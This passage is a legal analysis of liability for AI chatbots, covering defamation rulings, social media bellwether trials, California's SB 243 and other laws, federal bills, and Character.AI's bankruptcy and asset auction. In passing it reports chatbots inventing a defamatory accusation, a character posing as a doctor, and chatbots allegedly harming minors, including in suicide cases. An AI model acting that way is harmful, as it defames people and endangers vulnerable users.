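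In defamation cases, where nobody argues about design, a court may treat a chatbot's words very differently. In Walters, ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. The Georgia judge gave OpenAI summary judgment because the statement had no defamatory meaning, the host, a public figure, could show neither negligence nor "actual malice", and he could recover no damages. The malice rule comes from the First Amendment. *The Listener's First Amendment* therefore interprets the decision as contrary to Conway's, with ordinary publishing law applied as if a person had written the output.

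OpenAI won that case, but other chatbot companies may lose theirs. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Protected speech can still lead to damages. Courts have spent decades working out when it does in defamation cases, but they have no such settled rules for a conversation that harms the person having it.

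In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026), Daniel Lyons complains that Conway "punted" on whether chatbot output is protected speech and that the settlement left the question unanswered. He argues that many chatbot outputs are protected and that courts should handle AI suits accordingly. Because he says "many" and not all, a judge could accept his argument and protect an essay on tax policy, but still let a jury consider what a chatbot wrote to a child in crisis.

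### The social media trials in Los Angeles

The closest equivalent to a trial of Garcia's case was a social media trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. A young woman said she had become addicted to Google's YouTube and Meta's Instagram as a child because of how the companies had designed them. In March the jury found both companies negligent and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million (Claims Journal's *Google's YouTube Settles Case Over Social Media Harm to Children* (2026)). In June the judge refused to set the verdict aside.

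The plaintiff won without a product liability claim. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts that in October 2023 the judge dismissed the product liability claims in this litigation, holding that social media platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims continue. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases also decides that an app is not a product, the families suing would lose their strict liability claims but could still win by proving that the company was careless. They would then have a greater need for the company's internal documents.

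Both companies had relied on Section 230 and the First Amendment. The judge had earlier ruled that Section 230 barred liability for some of the platforms' features, and she told the jury repeatedly not to base its verdict on protected activities. She rejected both defences again after the trial, though an appeals court may disagree. On free speech, she distinguished liability for content from liability for design, as Conway had done with product claims (Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*). The law firm reports that she was irritated with Meta for repeating an argument she had "rejected several times", while YouTube had only preserved it for an appeal.

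Chatbot cases differ from the Instagram case in two ways, one of which helps plaintiffs and the other defendants. Section 230 covers at least the posts on Instagram, because other users write most of them. It is a much weaker defence for a chatbot company, whose own model writes the replies. But design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot. Instagram's endless feed works the same way whatever the posts show, while the alleged defect in a chatbot is often a tendency to write certain kinds of sentence.

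The verdict also suggests that a jury will accept a causation argument based on one person's history and disputed science, which would have encouraged Garcia. But the woman in Los Angeles was alive to describe what had happened to her, and her lawyers did not have to overcome the old rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation.

Since then the companies have mostly avoided juries. The second Los Angeles case concerned R.K.C., a 16-year-old boy from Florida who said he had used social media since he was about eight and had suffered from depression, anxiety and lost sleep. He sued four companies. YouTube settled with him on confidential terms in June 2026, about a month before the trial was due. His lawyers said that its decision to avoid a jury "speaks for itself" (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). The settlement is weaker evidence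 of fault than they suggest, for the same reasons that the Garcia settlement was weak evidence. The trial slipped to the autumn, and on 30 October, during jury selection, Meta settled too, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

These trials are "bellwethers", test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. In June 2026, more than 3,300 similar suits were pending in California's state courts and another 2,600 in federal court there. If all 3,300 state suits produced the same $6 million as the March verdict, the total would be almost $20 billion. Many plaintiffs would win less or nothing, but with that much at stake, a company might pay one boy a large sum to avoid a second verdict.

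Chatbot litigation has not yet reached bellwether trials, the test cases that help parties value similar claims. Because the January 2026 settlement came before any such trial, it gave later plaintiffs no figure to use as a starting point. Even a small public verdict would have given them more information.

Other plaintiffs have had mixed results against the same companies. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of its apps, more than sixty times the Los Angeles verdict, so the nine state suits may be the most expensive threat to OpenAI. A Kentucky school district got $27 million from four companies before its trial. But in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four other districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). Courts tend to be stricter with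 plaintiffs who are further removed from the person who used the product.

### California's SB 243 and other state laws

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish its details. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly say that it is not. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

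For liability, the most important part of SB 243 is the right to sue. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order to stop it, damages of $1,000 per violation or the actual loss, whichever is greater, and legal fees. Families must show a violation but not that the chatbot is a product. The law's duties are modest, so a company with a reasonable protocol may have complied even if the protocol failed in a particular case. The family would then have to rely on a negligence claim, which SB 243 still allows.

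The extra duties towards minors depend on whether the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out their users' ages. Age-estimation software like Character.AI's could therefore make users safer but also add to a company's legal duties.

Emma's suit includes a claim under SB 243 and may become an early test of the law, which covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Google can argue that an AI feature in a search engine is not such a system, and Emma's lawyers can answer that it behaved like one, as Senator Padilla said of ChatGPT. Google might also object that a California statute does not protect a child in North Carolina. Some of the messages may fall outside the law because Emma began using Gemini heavily in December 2025, before SB 243 took effect.

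New York's similar law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law gives families no right of their own to sue. A parent in Albany would therefore have different remedies from a parent in Los Angeles whose child received the same messages.

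More states have been legislating, and K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) expects their statutes to strengthen the trend towards product liability as the main way to sue over AI. The firm also points to the European Union's new directive on defective products, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive states that software, including AI, is a product, which Conway had to infer from cases about Lyft and Grindr. It also counts medically recognised harm to mental health as damage. But its preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, so European judges will have to decide whether a chatbot's reply is mere information, much as American judges do.

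### The bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to Bloomberg Government, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. The bill classifies AI systems as products and creates a federal claim for faults including defective design and failure to warn. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to waive users' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. This would probably cover a clause like the $100 cap that A.F. described to the Senate.

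Under such a law, Garcia would not have had to argue that an app is a product, but who caused her son's death would still have been in dispute. Defendants could also still raise a free-speech defence, since Congress cannot override the First Amendment by defining words as a product. If a court held that a chatbot's replies are fully protected speech, the First Amendment would be an obstacle to the new federal claim, as it would be to the older state claims.

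The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. As introduced, it let public officials seek fines of up to $100,000. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026, but it still had to pass the full Senate and the House. A ban would help families in court even without giving them a right to sue, because they could plead a violation as negligence per se. Garcia did this with a Florida statute aimed at people who prey on children online, and a law about chatbots would fit such claims far better.

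Congress could also hurt plaintiffs by overriding state law, which Garcia asked it not to do. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. However, an executive order cannot repeal ordinary negligence law, which is the main basis for the suits against OpenAI.

### How lawyers and insurers see the risk

Law firms mostly advise AI companies to act as if they made products, whatever the courts eventually decide. *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), from the legal publisher Chambers, explains why: courts tend to look at one feature at a time, asking whether a warning, default setting or safeguard works like something product law already covers. A family can therefore get past a motion to dismiss without proving that software in general is a product. Chambers also warns that a company may have to hand over its safety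 tests and design documents even if it eventually wins. Character.AI was in a similar position in late 2025, when Conway's ruling had not required it to pay damages but discovery was under way.

The same pressure could make chatbots less useful. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* argues that civil suits may restrict what people can ask an AI more than any statute does, and that companies would first cut back the information users value most. Medical information is a likely example. The fear is reasonable, but a broad verdict for the plaintiffs would have to come first, and no jury is yet known to have returned a verdict in a chatbot suicide case.

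Insurers have less information than the lawyers do, because they normally price a risk from past claims, and the largest known set of chatbot claims was settled on confidential terms. The publicly known amounts come from social media cases and range from $6 million for one woman to $375 million for one state. Some insurers would rather not cover the risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, has offered general liability clauses that exclude injuries arising from generative AI. Google could pay a large judgment without insurance, but a startup might not be able to, so a family could win its case against one and collect very little.

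## The claims left open and Character.AI's bankruptcy

The January 2026 settlement ended only the claims of the families who signed it. Several other claims against Character.AI were still open on 12 October 2026, when the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. The filing left those claims in place but changed whom an injured family can sue and how much the family is likely to collect.

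### Claims outside the settlement

A Virginia family that sued Character.AI in December 2025, a few weeks before the settlement, was not part of it. Kentucky's suit of 8 January 2026 was also still open. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) described it as the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. The state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. The demand for profits will probably produce little, because the company was losing about $8 million a month. An injunction could matter more, because a court can enforce it in public, unlike any promises in the families' confidential agreements.

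Pennsylvania took action in May 2026 over a character that posed as a doctor. States generally forbid practising medicine without a licence, whether or not a patient is harmed. If Pennsylvania relies on such a rule, it can avoid having to prove causation, which would have been very hard for Garcia.

Other private claimants have appeared in the bankruptcy. On 29 October a guardian for a child identified as A.D. filed a statement about the company's sale plans, and lawyers for a woman named Nicole Spense sent comments, as Rijo reported in *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026). A child represented by a guardian in a case usually has their own claim, so A.D. probably has one against the company.

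Many more people could still sue. In many states, the time limit for suing over an injury to a child does not start until the child turns 18. A girl who used the app at 12 in 2024 will turn 18 in 2030, and in a state that allows two years she could sue until 2032. By then Character Technologies will probably have no business or money.

### Running costs and lawsuits as causes of the failure

Colin Adams, the chief executive, attributed the company's problems to "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the app running, and that it would otherwise close the app. A court application is more specific and lists high costs as the first cause, "coupled with potential litigation related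 liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

The company's finances support that order. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million from subscriptions and advertising, or 44 cents for each of its 12 million monthly users. If it was losing about $8 million a month, it was spending about $13 million, or about $1.10 per user.

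Computing must have been a large part of that spending. Because the model processes the conversation again for every reply, a subscriber who chats for three hours a day costs far more to serve than one who chats only on Sundays. Both pay $9.99 a month, so the app's heaviest users were probably its least profitable.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company called its legal costs a contributing cause but said its business was unsustainable even without them. Lawsuits alone could explain the losses only if they cost about $8 million a month, more than the company's revenue. Five cases that never reached trial are unlikely to have cost that much, although a large payment to the families could have used up cash that would have kept the company running longer.

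The lawsuits also affected potential buyers. Before the bankruptcy filing, 28 of them looked at the company and only one made an offer, which was unusable. The company's banker blamed the "overhang" of litigation and regulation, according to Rijo's *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026). The banker had an obvious reason to blame legal problems for the failure to sell, and the company's monthly losses would have put off most buyers anyway. But once a court could sell the business free of old claims, at least two bidders competed for it and the cash on offer rose from $10 million to $24.7 million. This gives the banker's explanation some support, though a firm deadline may also have helped.

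Most of the company's losses therefore came from running costs, though the lawsuits help explain why it looked for a buyer in bankruptcy court.

Character.AI still had $59.4 million in cash when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Rijo's *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (2026), enough to cover about seven months of losses. It also had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Bankruptcy petitions report debts in broad bands, and the band that starts at $50 million ends at $100 million, so the true figure may be much higher. A company doesn't have to be insolvent to use Chapter 11, and one that waits until its cash is gone can't pay for an orderly sale.

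However, 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees had gone to Disney, and only 18 remained to run the app. By its own account, the company had 37 people working on safety alone a year earlier.

### What bankruptcy does to an injured family

Suppose the Parker family sued Character.AI and Google in the summer of 2026 because their son became ill after a year on the app.

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, federal law immediately paused the Parkers' suit against it. This pause, called the automatic stay, prevents creditors from racing each other to the company's money. The Parkers cannot take the company to trial or collect a judgment from it without the bankruptcy judge's permission. Judges sometimes grant this, for example when a family agrees to collect only from the company's insurer.

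The pause does not apply to governments enforcing safety and consumer laws. Kentucky can probably continue its suit and could win an injunction. It could also get a judgment for penalties, but it would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy, like other creditors.

The Parkers' next step is to file a proof of claim, a short form stating how much the company owes them and why. The court sets a deadline, and a creditor who misses it usually gets nothing. The company may dispute the claim. A bankruptcy judge can estimate what an injury claim is worth for purposes like a creditors' vote, but federal law leaves the final decision on injury and death claims to an ordinary trial court, and the family keeps its right to a jury. Most families settle, because a trial would cost both sides money that the company may not have.

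The Parkers know about the deadline because they have already sued, so the company has to write to them. Other families may never hear of it. Character.AI says its 163 million users are not creditors and proposed to inform them through blog posts and links in the app, according to Rijo's *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (2026). That is reasonable for the great majority, who have lost nothing, but it is a poor way to reach the parents of an injured child, who are likely to have deleted the app.

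A child can also lose a claim before anyone knows she has one. Delaware's federal courts follow a 2010 appeals decision about asbestos, which held that a claim arises when a person is exposed to a product, even if she falls ill years later. Under that rule, a teenager who used Character.AI before October 2026 may already be a creditor. But the judges added that a court must consider whether she had fair notice before it treats her claim as lost.

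In a bankruptcy, lenders with a right to particular property, such as a mortgage, are paid first from that property. The lawyers, bankers and others who work on the bankruptcy are paid next, followed by certain wages and taxes. The Parkers are in the group after that, the general unsecured creditors, along with unpaid suppliers. Shareholders are last and usually get nothing.

Unsecured creditors share what is left in proportion to their claims. If $30 million remains for claims of $60 million, a family with a $4 million claim collects $2 million. In a liquidation, penalties and punitive damages are paid only after these claims. The Parkers' claim for compensation would therefore come before Kentucky's penalties, but any punitive damages a jury awarded them would come after other unsecured creditors' claims.

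### A sale free of earlier claims

Character.AI is selling its assets under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a court transfer them "free and clear" of earlier claims. If it does, the Parkers cannot sue the new owner for what happened to their son. Their claim attaches to the money the buyer paid, and they wait for their share.

This rule gives creditors more money overall, since a buyer who feared an unknown number of lawsuits would offer much less. The disadvantage is that the app can continue with the same characters and model under an owner who owes nothing to the children the app may already have harmed. The buyer is still responsible for its own conduct, so if a character encourages a child to hurt himself in 2027, his family can sue the new owner.

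In November, the opening bidder for the app signed a contract that required the judge to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" from before the sale, as Rijo reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

Such a finding may not bind a family that never received proper notice. In its 2009 bankruptcy, General Motors sold most of its business to a new company, under an order that protected the new company from old claims. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York allowed some owners of cars with a defective ignition switch to sue the new company. The court reasoned that the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had sent these owners no direct notice.

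That decision does not bind the court in Delaware, but a family could use it. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company's data include internal risk scores for users it flagged. If those scores identify children who wrote about suicide, their parents could argue that the company knew who might have a claim and should have written to them. The company could answer that a flagged message is not evidence of an injury, and that writing to parents might reveal a child's private conversations.

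The company's draft order treated a creditor's failure to object as consent to the sale. This would have made objections harder and counted parents who had never heard of the sale as agreeing to it. The company removed that paragraph from the revised version filed on 4 November.

### Google and the founders

The automatic stay protects only the bankrupt company, so the Parkers can normally continue their case against Google, which is solvent, and against Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas if a court has jurisdiction over them. Judges occasionally extend the stay to a co-defendant, usually because a judgment against it would in effect be a judgment against the bankrupt company.

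Google also can't use Character.AI's bankruptcy to get rid of claims against itself. In 2024, in a case about Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot, without the claimants' consent, take away their claims against someone who has not filed for bankruptcy. Purdue's owners had offered billions of dollars for that protection.

One drawback for a family suing Google is that Google is responsible only for its own wrongs, so the Parkers would need evidence that it helped to build the app or knowingly helped Character.AI to do harm. They might have less evidence than Garcia had, because their son used the app after the founders had returned to Google and Character.AI had made plans to switch to freely available models.

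The other drawback is that many states, including Florida, divide damages by fault. If a jury awarded $10 million and assigned 80% of the fault to Character.AI and 20% to Google, Google would owe $2 million. The Parkers would have to claim the other $8 million in the bankruptcy and might collect only part of it. In a state that holds each wrongdoer liable for the whole award, they could demand all $10 million from Google.

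### Payments in the 90 days before the filing

Families who settled in January may also be at some risk of having to return money. When a failing company pays one creditor in full just before filing for bankruptcy, less remains for the others. Bankruptcy law therefore allows the company, or a trustee who takes over from it, to sue for the return of certain payments, called preferences, made in the 90 days before the filing. For Character.AI, that period began on 14 July 2026.

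To recover a payment to a family, the company would have to show that it paid with its own money, that it already owed the debt, that it was insolvent at the time, and that the family received more than it would have in a liquidation. It would not have to show that anyone did anything wrong. The law presumes that a company was insolvent during those 90 days, though a creditor can try to prove otherwise.

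The dates suggest that some payments could fall within the period. On 31 July the Colorado parties were still waiting for a judge to approve the settlement for a child. If Character.AI owed money for that child, it probably paid after 14 July or had not paid by the time it filed. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that Garcia's case in Florida ended for good only in October 2026. Defendants often pay shortly before a final dismissal, so Garcia may have received a payment in the summer or early autumn, though she may also have received it before July.

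A family's best defence would be that Google or an insurer paid the money from its own funds, in which case Character.AI's other creditors lost nothing and have nothing to recover. A family could also show that all unsecured creditors will be paid in full, since nobody would then have received more than a fair share.

Two other common defences would probably fail. Suppliers can often keep payments made in the ordinary course of business, but settling a lawsuit over a child's death probably isn't ordinary business. A creditor can also keep a payment if it gave the company new value in exchange. The families gave up their lawsuits, but the statute limits new value to things such as money, goods, services and credit.

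A family that had to return its money would get an unsecured claim for the same amount. A family that Character.AI had promised to pay, but had not paid by 12 October, already has an unsecured claim. If Google had also promised to pay the full sum, the family could ask Google for it.

The company might decide not to sue bereaved parents to take money back, because the suit would be unpopular and would recover only a small sum. But whoever decides has a duty to all the creditors, who may include other injured children. The company or a trustee normally has two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue.

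### The auction

Character.AI divided its assets into two parts. The first was a licence to its technology, for which Disney offered $20 million. Disney was the "stalking horse", an opening bidder whose offer sets a minimum price for the auction. In return, Disney was to receive $700,000 if it was outbid. A rival had to offer at least $21.7 million.

Disney was an unlikely rescuer because in 2025 it had demanded that Character.AI remove all Disney characters, alleging that the chatbots were "in some cases" sexually exploitive and damaging to its reputation, according to the Kentucky Attorney General. By the time of the bankruptcy, Disney had hired most of the company's staff and paid $7.5 million. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* records that the two companies signed a services agreement on 18 September, more than three weeks before the filing.

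The second part was the app, with its brand, models and users. On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the day before, as the opening bidder, at $10 million in cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that publicity would expose the backer's investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon accepted the bid only on condition that the backer be named, and it was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The name matters to users because such a new company has no record on safety or privacy to examine.

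The auction took place on 1 December. Character.AI announced the next day, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs had won the app with a bid worth more than $32 million and that Disney would get its licence for $20 million. Immersive Holdings would buy the app if Smirks and Pangs failed to complete the purchase.

Only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The remaining $7 million or so may consist largely of debts that the buyer agrees to take over, as the November contract provided. This would help the creditors who are owed those debts, and indirectly help the others by reducing the number of claims, but it would add no money to the fund from which an injured family would be paid.

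| Asset | Buyer | Opening bid | Winning bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive licence to the technology, and certain legal claims | Disney | $20 million | $20 million |
| App, brand, models and adult users' accounts | Smirks and Pangs | $10 million in cash, plus assumed debts | Over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash |

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash, for a company that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023.

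Even so, the creditors could do fairly well by the standards of failed startups. If the company loses $20 million between the filing and the end of the year, it will have about $39 million in cash left. The app would add $24.7 million and Disney another $12.5 million, assuming that Disney's earlier payment counts towards the price. That makes about $76 million, before lawyers' and bankers' fees, to pay debts of between $50 million and $100 million. This estimate could be far too high if a lender has first claim on the cash. The injury claims are also uncertain, and one jury award could change each creditor's share.

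### The states' objections

State attorneys general began to intervene two days after the bankruptcy filing. In a notice on 14 October, they said that any sale had to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company then offered bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states had asked for. On 30 October Shannon indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules, but this did not decide whether the sale itself was lawful.

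By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names them all. They include Florida, Colorado and New York, where three of the settled cases began or the children lived, but not Texas.

The states objected mainly to the sale of users' chats. They argued that state law forbids the company to sell users' personal information, especially conversations that people had as minors or that contain sensitive details. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, added that the company had promised users not to sell their data. Hong reports that the November contract did not limit how the buyer could use the information or pass it on. When a bankrupt company's privacy policy restricts the transfer of personal data, the court normally needs advice from an independent privacy ombudsman before it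 can approve the sale. An official appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman on 18 November.

After the auction, Character.AI said that the buyer would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. It also disputed that the deal was a sale of data, because the buyer would run the app and users needed their chat histories to continue. That point is fair as far as it goes, since someone who has spent a year writing a detective story with a character would be upset to lose it.

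The exclusion addresses the most alarming objection, but it has gaps. If a child gave a false birth date and the age model missed it, the child's account looks like an adult's. The announcement also excludes accounts of people who are under 18 now, whereas the states objected to chats that people wrote when they were under 18. The buyer could therefore have a conversation in which a 19-year-old confided in a therapist character at 15. J.F., the boy in the Texas case, is now an adult, so his account, if it still exists, might not be excluded on age alone.

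The excluded data includes the children's chat logs, which Kentucky, the Virginia family and any later plaintiff may need as evidence. The logs would stay with a company that has sold its business, and somebody would have to pay to store them securely until the cases end. Deleting them at once would protect the children's privacy but could destroy the best evidence of what happened to them.

The buyer is also getting the models, which raise a harder question. Jones points out that a model can retain personal details from its training text, so deleting a child's chats does not remove everything the company made from them. He asks whether Setzer's conversations are part of that text. Jones and the states cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission required companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. The commission did so in 2022 with WW International, formerly Weight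 Watchers, over an app that had collected information from children under 13. Garcia asked for the same remedy in 2024.

Those orders are useful examples, but they do not show that a bankruptcy judge should do the same. The companies had agreed to them to settle a regulator's accusations, whereas no court has found that Character.AI trained its models unlawfully. Jones proposes a more modest step, pausing the sale while someone examines Character.AI's records of where its training data came from. The states say the company told the buyer it had such records. But each month of delay would cost about $8 million, most of which would otherwise go to creditors.

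Injured families may want the models destroyed, but they are also creditors who gain from a higher sale price, and the app would be worth very little without its models. The states have less of a conflict because their main interest is in future users.

Their last objection was that nobody could take over the app without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require. A new owner has to obey those laws anyway, but the ban on open-ended chat for minors was Character.AI's own decision. The company says that Smirks and Pangs is "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards. But the buyer made no such promise in the November contract, and Character.AI's own assurances about consent and age checks were to expire when the sale closed.

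Shannon is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete them around 31 December. He could approve them, reject them, or add conditions on chats and safety. Under the November contract, the order could not impose duties that the buyer had not accepted. If that term survived the auction, strict conditions might allow Smirks and Pangs to withdraw. Immersive Holdings would then have the right to buy the app. If Immersive also withdrew, Character.AI would probably have to shut the app down. That would protect future users but leave the creditors without the $24.7 million.
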